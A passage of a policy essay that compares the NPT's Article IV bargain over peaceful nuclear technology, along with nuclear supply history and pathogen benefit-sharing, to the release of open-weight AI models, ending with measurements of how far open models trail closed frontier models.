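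The August 1967 draft resembles an open release, because both let everyone share in the information and require nobody to do more. States without nuclear technology found that insufficient and spent the next nine months adding equipment, materials and a duty to help. Open weights do offer more than the draft did in one way, since a published model is a working product that a state with enough computers can use the same day. A state without enough computers is closer to the position of the states that were offered information in 1967 but also wanted equipment and materials.

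### Payment, or a right states already had

Readers of the treaty disagree about whether Article IV was a concession the nuclear powers made in exchange for other states' restraint or a statement of a right that states already had.

The drafting history contains good evidence that the treaty offered help with peaceful nuclear energy in exchange for giving up the bomb. One of the five principles the General Assembly set for the treaty in 1965 called for an "acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. Amintore Fanfani, Italy's foreign minister, took this literally and proposed in August 1967 that the nuclear powers transfer fissile material to the states that gave up the bomb. Those states would have paid a reduced price, which Shaker describes as compensation for their renunciation. The committee praised the plan but never seriously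 examined it. In *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, a collection of documents from the negotiations, Burr (2018) concludes that the superpowers backed Mexico's proposals to win support for the treaty among states without nuclear weapons. This implies that the proposals offered those states something they didn't already have.

The case for peaceful use as a right begins with the word "inalienable", since a treaty cannot grant as payment what it describes as already belonging to every party. In 1968 Romania's delegate to a conference of non-nuclear-weapon states called peaceful nuclear energy inherent in each state's sovereign right to independent economic development. Willy Brandt, then West Germany's foreign minister, told his parliament in 1967 that the country would accept nothing that hindered peaceful use, because its future as a modern industrial state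 depended on it. He wanted an assurance that West Germany would give up nothing but the bomb. Nuclear Policy 101 adds that some negotiators thought all nations would be better off if they gave up nuclear arms and promoted peaceful uses instead. On that view, the nuclear powers should share the technology without reservation, as part of a common project.

Each reading seems right about one paragraph of Article IV. Paragraph 1 recognises an existing freedom, since no state needed American permission to study physics or build its own reactor. But Italy did need uranium from abroad, and in paragraph 2 the suppliers promised co-operation that they had not owed before.

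If access to AI is something to exchange for restraint, whoever holds the technology can trade it or give it away, and a company that publishes a capable model reduces what its government can offer. The bargain would also require all the promised access, and one model is at best the first part of it. Recipients who had accepted restraint in return for continuing access could complain, as the Belgian delegate foresaw, if further access did not follow.

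If peaceful use is a right, leading states have no permission to use AI that they can legitimately trade. A government that downloads a model exercises its own freedom and owes no restraint in return, so the developer has not given away any legitimate bargaining power. Leading states could still trade their help, because a freedom to use AI does not oblige anybody to supply chips. Some advocates go further and claim a right to the benefits themselves. *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, warns that concentrated computing power and investment may undermine the internationally recognised right to share in the benefits of scientific progress. "Global Majority" means the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and elsewhere in which most people live.

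The right in Article IV applies only in conformity with Articles I and II. A similar right to AI would need an equivalent of those articles, and published weights come without one.

The drafting record weakens the reading of Article IV as an inducement to join the treaty, for a reason that also bears on open weights. An inducement works only if those who refuse the bargain go without it, and the NPT's negotiators never quite arranged that. Paragraph 2 directs co-operation "especially" to parties, which Shaker takes to mean mainly but not only to them. When a senator asked whether the treaty distinguished between signatories and others in nuclear co-operation, Secretary of State William Rogers said he did not think so. At the 1968 conference Pakistan proposed that suppliers give no nuclear assistance to a state that had neither joined the treaty, nor renounced nuclear weapons in some other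 binding way, nor accepted safeguards. Shaker thinks the proposal was aimed at India, which objected, as did several others. The delegates voted on it in parts, and only a request to admit foreign students and scientists to nuclear institutions passed.

After the first Review Conference in 1975, the United States began to favour parties to the treaty when it donated technical help through the IAEA, but it did not extend this preference to reactor exports. The firm condition on supply was the safeguards clause in Article III, which covered supply to every non-nuclear-weapon state, whether or not it had joined the treaty. An AI access bargain modelled on how the NPT worked in practice would attach its conditions to each transfer, whereas publishing a model's weights transfers the model without conditions.

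### The quarrel over enrichment

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs need. Enrichment raises that share to about 3 per cent for many reactors and as high as 90 per cent for weapons, and a plant reaches the higher figure by repeating the same process. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, which can also be used in a reactor or a bomb. Article IV does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, so parties have argued ever since about whether its right to peaceful use covers them.

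When the treaty opened for signature, only the five nuclear-weapon states were producing enriched uranium. Spain's delegate told the 1968 conference that their keeping the enrichment technique to themselves went against the spirit of Article IV. Switzerland drafted a resolution calling for effective access to the nuclear powers' secret technology, above all enrichment. The version that passed only invited those powers to tell the IAEA regularly whether they might declassify anything.

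Shaker sees no sign that the resolution moved them and thinks competition did more. West Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom agreed in March 1970 to develop centrifuge enrichment together, and by October the United States showed signs of being ready to share its own method with several allies. But after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, the main suppliers agreed on common export guidelines, and a US law of 1978 restricted exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology. Non-aligned governments, meeting in Havana in 1979, condemned the suppliers' "monopolistic policies".

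The legal argument is over how to read the phrase "in conformity with Articles I and II". Bunn, in *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, holds that enrichment and plutonium separation do not breach the treaty if a state carries them out for peaceful purposes under IAEA inspection, as Japan does. Others fear that a state could use this right as cover to move closer to a bomb. FAS's *Fighting Proliferation* describes critics who want the rest of the treaty read in light of the bans in Articles I and II, but it concedes that a substantial negotiating record supports the "fullest possible exchange". Christopher Ford gave the American position to the 2005 Review Conference in *NPT Article IV*, dismissing as spurious the claims of certain states that others were wrongfully trying to halt their legitimate nuclear programmes.

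The most recent Review Conference did not settle the matter, because it adopted nothing on Article IV or any other article. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026) reports that its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, prepared four versions of an outcome document covering disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026) reports that he withheld the last version on 22 May because the parties could not agree on how to address Iran's nuclear programme and the US-Israeli war on Iran. It was the third review in a row to fail. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) notes that the parties nonetheless expressed general support for peaceful nuclear technology under safeguards.

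Suppliers of enriched uranium could sell the fuel and keep the enrichment plant. Similarly, a developer that offers hosted access sells a model's answers and keeps the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives away the model itself, which can be used for both peaceful and harmful purposes. It still keeps the chips and methods needed to build a better one, so for many recipients the dispute would shift to access to those. That dispute has already started. *Voice and Access in AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how concerns about dual use and commercial interests lead states with frontier AI to adopt restrictive policies.

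### What a release supplies, item by item

The table compares seven elements of the NPT's arrangement with the release of one capable open-weight model. Six come from Article IV, some of them only on a generous reading. The last, inspection, comes from Article III and is what recipients accepted in return.

| Element | In the NPT | With one open release | Does the release supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
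| Freedom from being prevented | No party may read the treaty as removing the right to peaceful use | Nobody can stop a state using its copy, but suppliers can refuse it chips | In part |
| Information | "Fullest possible exchange" of scientific and technological information | The finished parameters, usually without the training data or full method | In part |
| Equipment and materials | The exchange includes both | None | No |
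| Non-discrimination | Parties hold the right without discrimination | The same file for everyone, including states outside any agreement | Yes, unless the licence or platform excludes some users |
| Help for poorer states | Able parties co-operate, with regard to developing areas | No fee for the model, but no money, training or help in adapting it | In part |
| Legal entitlement to future technology | A continuing undertaking, which the parties extended indefinitely in 1995 | None, since the developer may keep its next model closed | No |
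| Inspection in return | Safeguards on all peaceful nuclear material in non-nuclear-weapon states | None | No |

Of the things Article IV promised, an open-weight release fully supplies only non-discrimination, which it extends to everyone, while the treaty protected only its parties. It partly supplies freedom, information and help for poorer states. It does not supply equipment or any entitlement to later technology, which were close to what Italy and Nigeria had to fight for. The leading states get no inspection in return, which is the reason they would bargain at all.

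Nuclear knowledge had a similar limit. Shaker quotes a writer who observed that few states had the industry to turn scientific information into a working nuclear programme, however widely it was published. Weights are easier to use than a physics paper, and a state that only wants to run a translation service may have little need for what open weights leave out.

The table could overstate what remains to be traded, because it measures a release against the wording of Article IV, and suppliers have rarely felt bound to do everything that wording suggests. A leading state under a similarly loose duty to "co-operate in contributing" could point to the models its companies publish and claim it had done its part. Recipients could answer that the duty falls on governments, and that a company's marketing decision does not count as government co-operation. That answer would be weaker if the government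 had encouraged the release.

It also matters whether a developer publishes once or keeps publishing. Regular releases of models close to the frontier would give recipients much of the value of an entitlement to future technology, without the legal guarantee. That guarantee might not be worth much, judging by the suppliers' conduct over enrichment.

The Swiss foundation ICT4Peace (2026) has proposed a bargain that includes open models. It argues that no binding regime on extreme AI risks will attract broad support unless access is part of the deal, and it cites the nuclear regime as a precedent. States would accept obligations on extreme risks but keep full discretion over matters such as deployment rules and industrial strategy. In return, they would get help adapting open models, pooled computing power in their region, and open foundation models treated as public goods, such as Switzerland's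 fully open Apertus. Developers who publish their models without such a bargain have already supplied much of this last benefit. Adapting models and pooling computing power require money and effort every year, so leading states can still make them conditional.

### Who controls the access

Some critics object to making access conditional. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue that sharing AI's benefits is likely to reinforce the dominance of the United States and China. They compare it to foreign aid as a form of soft power, but middle powers supply fewer AI resources than aid, so recipients have fewer alternatives and feel more pressure to choose a side. An American government might share benefits to entrench its own position, and its sharing may leave recipients dependent. Wiaterek and Snoeij add that earlier schemes, including those for genetic resources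 and outer space, rarely reduced such imbalances.

The complaint is older than AI. At the 1968 conference, the delegate of the United Arab Republic, as Egypt was then called, warned against turning developing countries into a nuclear market. He said they would buy finished products from the advanced states, as they had under semi-colonial trade, and become trapped in nuclear dependency.

This criticism applies more strongly to hosted access than to open weights, which no supplier can cut off. A recipient of published weights still depends on others for chips and newer models, and a country whose model everybody uses gains influence even if it attaches no conditions. But a critic who worries mainly about being cut off has good reason to prefer a release to a treaty.

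*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford paper published that December, responds to Wiaterek and Snoeij's criticism. Both are among its 19 authors, so it tries to design a scheme that avoids the problem more than it rebuts their criticism. The paper defines benefit-sharing as fair distribution of, and access to, AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". It combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. It also sets out what Global Majority states need in place before they can use what they receive.

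In this scheme, the condition concerns dangerous capabilities, not a recipient's choice of ally. This partly answers the charge of soft power and resembles Article IV, where the right to peaceful use does not extend to nuclear weapons. Published weights fit the framework awkwardly because they supply part of the technology transfer but none of the money, and releasing a model with dangerous capabilities permanently defeats the non-proliferation aim.

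The weak point is that somebody has to decide which capabilities are dangerous. The leading states have most of the expertise to make that decision and an obvious interest in the outcome. Uranium enrichment is a discouraging precedent, because suppliers restricted it in the name of safety and many other governments saw the restrictions as protecting a monopoly. *Voice and Access in AI* proposes arrangements that combine participation with safety assurance and an alignment of interests. Participation might at least give recipients a say in which capabilities are restricted.

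A fairer scheme would also require the leading states to give up more. Dennis and colleagues observe that sharing the resources for AI development helps states that want self-determination, but also raises security concerns about the spread of powerful technology. Sharing money is easier, but it gives recipients little say in how AI develops. The leading states are therefore most reluctant to share the resources that states seeking independence are asking for.

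Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest looking for recipients with their own bargaining power. Their example is India, OpenAI's second-largest market, which might use its position as a major customer to demand access to frontier capabilities and the means to develop such systems at home. India could already download open models when they wrote that.

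## What happened when nuclear knowledge and gene sequences were already public

When governments signed the NPT in 1968, anyone with a good technical library could read how a nuclear reactor worked. The leading nuclear states had published many of the designs in 1955. Governments still spent months arguing over the wording of the treaty's promise of help with peaceful nuclear energy, which should have been nearly worthless if publishing a technology ended all bargaining over it.

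### The blueprints at Geneva

Until 1954, American law kept most nuclear information from other countries, even Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first bombs. Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech of December 1953 proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium and other fissionable material to a new international agency, which would put it to peaceful use. Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act the following year so that the United States could share civilian nuclear technology abroad, and it soon had agreements with 37 countries. The agency Eisenhower proposed became the IAEA, which opened in 1957.

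Governments published technical details of nuclear reactors before the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) existed. In August 1955 the United Nations held a conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, the largest meeting it had ever convened. According to the IAEA, 38 governments submitted 1,067 papers and 1,428 people took part. *Industrial Use of Atom* (1955), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, describes the American delegation presenting "startled delegates" with eight volumes of technical blueprints, which were given to Homi Bhabha, the Indian physicist who presided over the conference. One volume gave details of six types of reactor in use in the United States, and the others covered subjects such as reactor physics, fuels and radiation shields. Earlier that day a Soviet physicist had disclosed full details of his country's first atomic power station,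 which had been running for a little over a year.

Before the conference, a group of governments that held nuclear secrets met to decide what they could publish. France was not a member, so it felt free to publish what it liked, and it disclosed a method of reprocessing used fuel for its plutonium. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French chemist who had worked on plutonium in Montreal during the war, recalled the episode in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Bertrand Goldschmidt* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986). He thought the Americans and the British "weren't very happy", because the French method was more or less their own. One government outside the group was enough to undo the group's restraint, and one developer outside a bargain can do the same by releasing model weights.

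### The goods that stayed scarce

According to The Press, the American delegation published a price list the day before it handed over the blueprints. It was the first that any country had issued for foreigners to buy or lease uranium (enriched or ordinary) and heavy water, a rare form of water that lets a reactor run on unenriched uranium. Most American reactor designs needed enriched uranium, and until the 1970s the United States was almost the only country able to export it outside the Soviet bloc, so the free blueprints created customers for American fuel.

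Washington also offered to pay half the cost of research reactors in friendly countries. Between 1954 and 1956 Eisenhower set aside 40,200 kilograms of fissionable material for reactors at home and abroad. In return, a country that signed a cooperation agreement promised to use what it received only for peaceful purposes and usually agreed to let American inspectors check. So governments were trading access for inspection one deal at a time more than ten years before the NPT, and the blueprints were not part of the trade.

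The United States refused to sell some nuclear technology at all. The gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. The National Security Archive (2015), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, reports that the United States tried to deny the centrifuge to any country that sought it. In 1954 the United States stopped a company in occupied Germany from selling centrifuges to Brazil, and by 1960 it was pressing its allies to keep their own centrifuge work secret.

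A bargain was still possible in 1968 because the knowledge that had been published was the least useful by itself. A state with all eight volumes still had to find engineers, money, a manufacturer for the reactor vessel and, above all, fuel. It could read about enrichment in general terms but could not buy an enrichment plant. According to Time's *Monster Conference* (1958), a report on the second Geneva meeting, the first meeting took the "secrecy lid" off fission reactors. Yet in the following decade the same few governments still decided who would get one.

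This is the best historical evidence that a bargain can still work after the knowledge is published, and it supports the point that releasing model weights raises the value of chips. But blueprints are much further from a working reactor than a weights file is from a working model. An open-weight release is closer to the Americans shipping every delegation a finished reactor and leaving it to buy the fuel, which would have left a supplier with far less to sell afterwards.

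The scarce nuclear goods also stayed scarce for a long time. A country that relied on American uranium in 1955 generally still relied on it in 1970, so a promise of supply kept its value while diplomats negotiated. The treaty's success does not prove that fuel persuaded anyone to sign, since many signatories had allies to protect them and did not want a bomb. India refused to sign, and the United States kept supplying fuel for India's power station.

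### India's reactors

Canada agreed in the mid-1950s to give India a research reactor, CIRUS, near Bombay, and the United States supplied the heavy water. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement gave nobody the right to inspect it, since international safeguards did not yet exist. The reactor started up in 1960. India then built a plant to separate plutonium from the used fuel, with the same general kind of chemistry that France had described at Geneva.

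On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device that contained plutonium from the CIRUS reactor and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. Canada considered this a breach of India's promise.

The options open to Canada and the United States next depended on the kind of reactor each had supplied. CIRUS ran on natural uranium, which India could mine and make into fuel, and its heavy water was already in the reactor. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but CIRUS ran until 2010. Canada had more influence over the two power reactors it was helping to build in Rajasthan, because one was unfinished. After Canada's engineers withdrew, India finished the second reactor without them, but it did not enter service until 1981. India went on to build more reactors developed from the Canadian design.

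India's American-built power station at Tarapur needed regular deliveries of enriched uranium, which India had no plant to make. In 1978 Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which set new conditions for such exports. States without nuclear weapons now had to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities, not only on the items they had imported. They needed American consent before reprocessing American-supplied fuel, and would lose their supply if they exploded a nuclear device. The act also required the president to renegotiate existing agreements to meet the new standard.

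India refused to open all its nuclear facilities to inspection. After a two-year grace period, President Carter approved two more fuel shipments for Tarapur in 1980, and the Senate allowed them by 48 votes to 46. In 1982 the United States and India settled the dispute by having France supply the fuel. China and Russia later supplied it too. India kept its weapons option and its power station, and in 1998 it tested nuclear weapons again.

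CIRUS resembles a downloaded model, which works for as long as its owner can maintain it, whatever the supplier later decides. Tarapur is more like hosted access because the supplier could stop deliveries at any time, although the threat to do so led to a change of supplier without changing India's policy.

The suppliers had seen that risk and tried to act together. Seven of them, including the Soviet Union and France, began meeting in London in 1975 and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 the group published guidelines that required safeguards on a list of nuclear exports and urged restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. It did not require buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material until 1992, although the American act had already done so for US exports. By then inspectors had discovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, an NPT member.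 In 2008 the group exempted India from the requirement.

Late conditions worked better on governments that needed more than fuel from the supplier. South Korea had agreed to buy a reprocessing plant from France but cancelled the purchase in 1976 under heavy American pressure. The United States could hold up credit for South Korea's next power reactor and, more seriously, raise doubts about the alliance that protected it from North Korea. The European Community, which had more alternatives, declined to renegotiate its agreement with the United States on the 1978 terms, and successive presidents renewed a waiver for it every year until a new agreement took effect in 1996.

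Nobody in these cases regained leverage over something already delivered. The supplier's influence came from the next fuel load, the next reactor or an alliance. A leading state would be in the same position after a company published a model, with the added disadvantage of never having had a contract with the recipient.

### Whether peaceful help spread the bomb

Political scientists have tried to measure whether peaceful nuclear help made recipients more likely to build weapons. The answer matters for an access bargain because a leading state must weigh any restraint it obtains against any dangerous capability it hands over.

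*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It compared countries year by year, controlling for factors such as industrial capacity and military disputes, and found that states with more of these agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme and to acquire a bomb. The effect was stronger where the recipient also had violent disputes with other states. It did not depend on sensitive transfers, since training scientists or supplying a research or power reactor also raised the likelihood. Harvard's Belfer Center, in its summary of the article, concludes that "'Proliferation-proof' nuclear assistance does not exist."

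*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) examines the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, a source of help that Fuhrmann's agreements leave out. The programme mainly serves developing countries and is the nearest thing to an institution for carrying out Article IV. The paper found that, from 1972 onwards, states that received IAEA help related to the nuclear fuel cycle (the production, use and reprocessing of reactor fuel) were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Most of the agency's other projects, in fields such as medicine and farming, have little to do with that cycle.

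Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, reached a different conclusion by studying nuclear energy programmes instead of agreements or aid projects. He found that, since nuclear power began in the mid-1950s, states with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons than states without them. He accepts that an energy programme gives a state more technical capacity, but argues that it also attracts foreign attention, which makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect and brings pressure to stop it. A country that relies on imported reactors and fuel also has more to lose from sanctions.

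Hymans (2011) questions the assumption that more civil nuclear help gives a country more capacity to build weapons. He argues that such help may often have hampered weapons work in developing countries, and uses Yugoslavia under Tito as his case. Foreign training and contacts gave scientists there a way out of badly run state projects, and many left. This single case doesn't establish how often civil help had that effect.

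None of these studies is an experiment, and the correlations could mislead in either direction. Governments that already wanted a bomb had reason to seek reactors as a first step. Governments with dangerous neighbours may have wanted both weapons and foreign partners, which would make them more likely to sign nuclear agreements and to start weapons programmes even if the agreements had no effect.

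| Invented example | States | States that sign | Weapons programmes among signers | Weapons programmes among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear a neighbour | 20 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| Do not | 80 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 40 | 4 (10%) | 1 (1.7%) |

The signers are about six times as likely to start a weapons programme, though signing did not cause this. The difference disappears when a researcher can measure fear and compare states with the same level of it. Fuhrmann controls for military disputes, but he cannot measure a government's private intentions. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) shows why this is a serious worry. It uses the same agreements to study which states suppliers chose to help, and finds that they favoured their allies, the enemies of their enemies and, if they were democracies, other democracies. So help went to states caught up in strategic rivalries,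 which have the strongest reasons to want a bomb.

Selection bias could also make nuclear energy programmes look safer in Miller's result than they are. If suppliers refused power reactors to the governments they most suspected of wanting weapons, the countries that got reactors would already have been less likely to seek weapons.

Another weakness is that few states have ever started a weapons programme, and only nine have nuclear weapons today. Reclassifying two or three countries, or changing a programme's start date, can noticeably change an estimate. The studies also count different things. An agreement may lead to little trade, and a country may get a great deal of help without building a power station. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues replied to Fuhrmann's article in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010). Kroenig's earlier work had pointed to a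 narrower danger, the transfer of enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and weapon designs.

All of this research is about whether access made weapons more likely, not whether it persuaded states to give them up. A regression on agreements or reactors cannot settle the second question without knowledge of what each government would have done if suppliers had refused. The findings are therefore weak evidence for or against the bargain as an inducement.

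Fuhrmann's and Miller's work is more informative about the risks of giving without conditions. If Fuhrmann is right, ordinary peaceful help carries some danger, and an open release carries it too, without securing any inspections in return. If Miller is right, the danger stays small because dependence on foreign suppliers exposes a recipient to scrutiny and makes sanctions hurt. Supplying chips or hosted access would have both effects, but a downloaded model has neither. Miller's optimism about nuclear energy therefore supports a bargain over compute but does not carry over to published weights.

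### Buyers with a choice of sellers

Tarapur got a new fuel supplier four years after the first one tightened its conditions. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, treats this as a general pattern. Without a cartel to regulate transfers, more suppliers mean fiercer competition, and buyers can use one seller's offer to get better terms from another. Sellers have a reason to relax their conditions or add sensitive technology to win orders. Some buyers then get a bomb, and others get close enough to build one quickly.

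China, Russia and the United States try to restrain this competition. Whether they succeed depends on how power is distributed in the world and how intense their own rivalry is. When it is intense, each fears that a customer it refuses will turn to a rival. Gheorghe's book *Market of Doom* divides the history into a competitive market up to 1974, a regulated one from 1975 to 1990, and tight control from 1991 to 2014. India, China and Israel got what they needed in the competitive years, while Brazil and Iraq came later, when suppliers were acting together.

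In 1974 the United States stopped taking new orders for enriched uranium because its plants were fully booked. The next year West Germany agreed to sell Brazil several power reactors and offered enrichment and reprocessing plants with them. American companies could not match that offer because Washington did not allow them to sell enrichment or reprocessing plants. West Germany kept to the deal despite strong American objections, but required IAEA safeguards. The enrichment process it supplied never worked on an industrial scale, and Brazil had to develop centrifuges on its own.

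Pakistan shows the limits of coordination among suppliers, whose joint refusal stopped a sale but could not prevent a theft. France agreed in 1976 to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant and withdrew in 1978 under American pressure. By then A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch contractor, had taken home designs for the centrifuge, which the United States had spent two decades trying to keep from other countries.

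Gheorghe credits the structure of the market with keeping the number of nuclear-armed states at nine, when some analysts had expected twenty-five or more. That is probably too much credit for one cause. Many states had little interest in a bomb, and others gave up the idea because an ally protected them. The NPT also entered into force just before her regulated period began, so the treaty, the shock of the Indian test and the easing of superpower rivalry all came within a few years of one another. She is more convincing on the narrower claim that states that wanted a bomb could get foreign help more easily in the early Cold War than later. A 2020 review published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, highlights her forecast that supply-side risk will be greatest in a world of several rival powers.

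Nuclear suppliers competed for thirty years but eventually agreed on common conditions, which is encouraging for an access bargain. They could do so because every sale took years to complete and governments could see it happening. France could still cancel the plant for Pakistan two years after signing the contract. Governments have no such time to act once a company has put a model on the internet, so suppliers of weights would have to agree on conditions before release. Suppliers of advanced chips and data centres are in a position closer to that of the nuclear exporters.

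### Influenza samples and published gene sequences

Poorer states have also tried to bargain with access to viruses. In the mid-2000s Indonesia had one of the world's worst outbreaks of H5N1 bird flu, and sent samples to a laboratory network run by the World Health Organization (WHO). It then learned that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians would probably be unable to afford. In 2007 it stopped sharing samples. In 2011 WHO's members adopted a framework under which vaccine makers that receive flu samples sign contracts, in which they can commit to set aside part of their pandemic production for WHO. Companies also help to pay for the laboratory network.

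Indonesia had leverage because manufacturers needed the virus itself. The contracts cover samples, not genetic sequences, and a company can now design a vaccine from a sequence alone. When Chinese scientists posted the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, the American company Moderna designed its vaccine within days, without a sample.

In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a briefing for negotiators, Love (2026) concludes that conditional access to pathogens gives no reliable leverage, because countries share them non-exclusively and companies can find other sources. He recommends enforcing obligations when governments authorise and buy the products, because they do have power over manufacturers at those points.

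Parties to the UN biodiversity convention had already moved from charging for access to charging for use. Their Cali Fund, launched in 2025, leaves sequences free to download and asks large companies that profit from them to make voluntary payments of 1 per cent of profits or 0.1 per cent of revenue. Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026) reports that by 10 November 2026 five small companies had paid a total of $10,588, against hopes of about $1 billion a year. Use is hard to trace because only 16 per cent of sequences in the main public databases carry a country of origin. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times's *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* said a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. At their October 2026 summit in Armenia, the parties confirmed the rates, as Miljö & Utveckling reported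 in *Cop17*, and left other rules to the next summit in 2028.

WHO's members are still negotiating over other pathogens. They adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but postponed its annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits from them. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, reports that more than 80 states proposed standard contracts that tie access to enforceable obligations from the start. The EU and other industrialised countries warned that rigid contracts could slow research and encourage companies to bypass the system. In July some developed countries wanted users to have anonymous access to sequences, which would make benefit-sharing unworkable, according to the Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. The ninth round ended on 13 November without a final text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser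 l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026), an AFP report, lists three more sessions before the May 2027 deadline.

The states asking for payment in these talks are mostly poorer ones. Schmidt, in *Das Geschäft mit der DNA der Natur*, notes that most of the biological diversity in the databases comes from the global South, while the companies that profit are mostly in the North. A poor state can't compel a foreign drug company to pay once the sequence is public. In an access bargain over AI, the states asking for something in return would be the leading ones, which have the companies, the chip suppliers and the larger markets. The empty Cali Fund is therefore a poor guide to what they could still obtain after a release. Use would still be hard to trace, because a government that downloads a model leaves even less of a record than a company that sells a medicine.

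## How far freely released models trail the frontier

A leading state can still offer access to models whose weights nobody has released. That offer has value only while open-weight models lag behind, and several groups now measure the lag. Most estimates for 2026 put the best open-weight models three to six months behind the best closed ones in general ability. Estimates for hacking tasks range from four to seven months.

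### Counting back to an older closed model

The usual way to measure the lag is to take the best open-weight model on a given date and count the days since a closed model first scored as high on the same test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with the Progress Index, a scale from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that allows comparison over several years. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. Other leading open models were further behind at release, with Llama 3.1 405B trailing by 71 days, Kimi K3 by 95 and DeepSeek-R1 by 130. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open model, was 175 days behind when it came out in December 2026.

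After an open model is released, the lag grows by a day every day until a better one comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, was 93 days behind by 3 December. Lags measured only on release days are therefore shorter than the average lag over time.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score, the Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the highest-scoring open model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

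"Not significantly better" is a lenient test. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from randomly resampled results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. If the open model's central estimate had to be higher, the average lag would be six months. Epoch AI also thinks its figure may be too low because the leading companies do not always release their best models and open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones.

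The lag shows little sign of vanishing soon. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a straight line to the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that it would reach zero around 3 December 2026. He doubted this result because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. Raschka's measured lag of 93 days on 3 December supported Dborin's doubt.

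### Months and points

The distance between open models and the frontier can be measured in time (how long ago the frontier was at the best open model's current level) or in score (how far ahead the frontier is today). *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, but by then the best closed model was 9 points ahead. The table gives both measures. Each row uses its own scale, so points are not comparable between rows.

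| Measurement | Best open score | Best closed score | Gap in score | Lag in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average for January to May 2026 | varies by day | varies by day | 8 points | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | 51 | 60 | 9 points | 3.4 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | 337 | 368 | 31 points | 93 days |

The best score on Epoch's index has been rising by about 14 to 15 points a year, so four months of progress should add about 5 points. The measured gap was 8 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11. The lenient test for catching up probably explains much of the difference, since 8 points is six to seven months of progress, close to the six months Epoch AI gets under the stricter test. GPT-5.5 scored about 8 points higher than GPT-5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months earlier.

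Frontier scores rise in jumps, which widen the gap in score without lengthening the lag in time. In late October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top of Epoch's index, just above Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). By 11 November Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe as above the earlier trend. The gap in score widened by about 7 points, but the lag in time did not change because the date on which the frontier had passed the best open model was already fixed.

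A state deciding whether to sign needs to know how long it would wait for a free model as good as the one on offer. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* calls the time a laggard will need to reach today's best the forward-looking gap, and contrasts it with the usual, backward-looking lag. If open models are 8 points behind and gain 14 to 15 points a year, the wait is between six and seven months. If a jump at the frontier leaves them 15 points behind, it is about a year. Anyone can measure the backward-looking lag, but the forward-looking gap is a forecast that depends on how much computing power the open developers will have.

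### A longer lag in hacking

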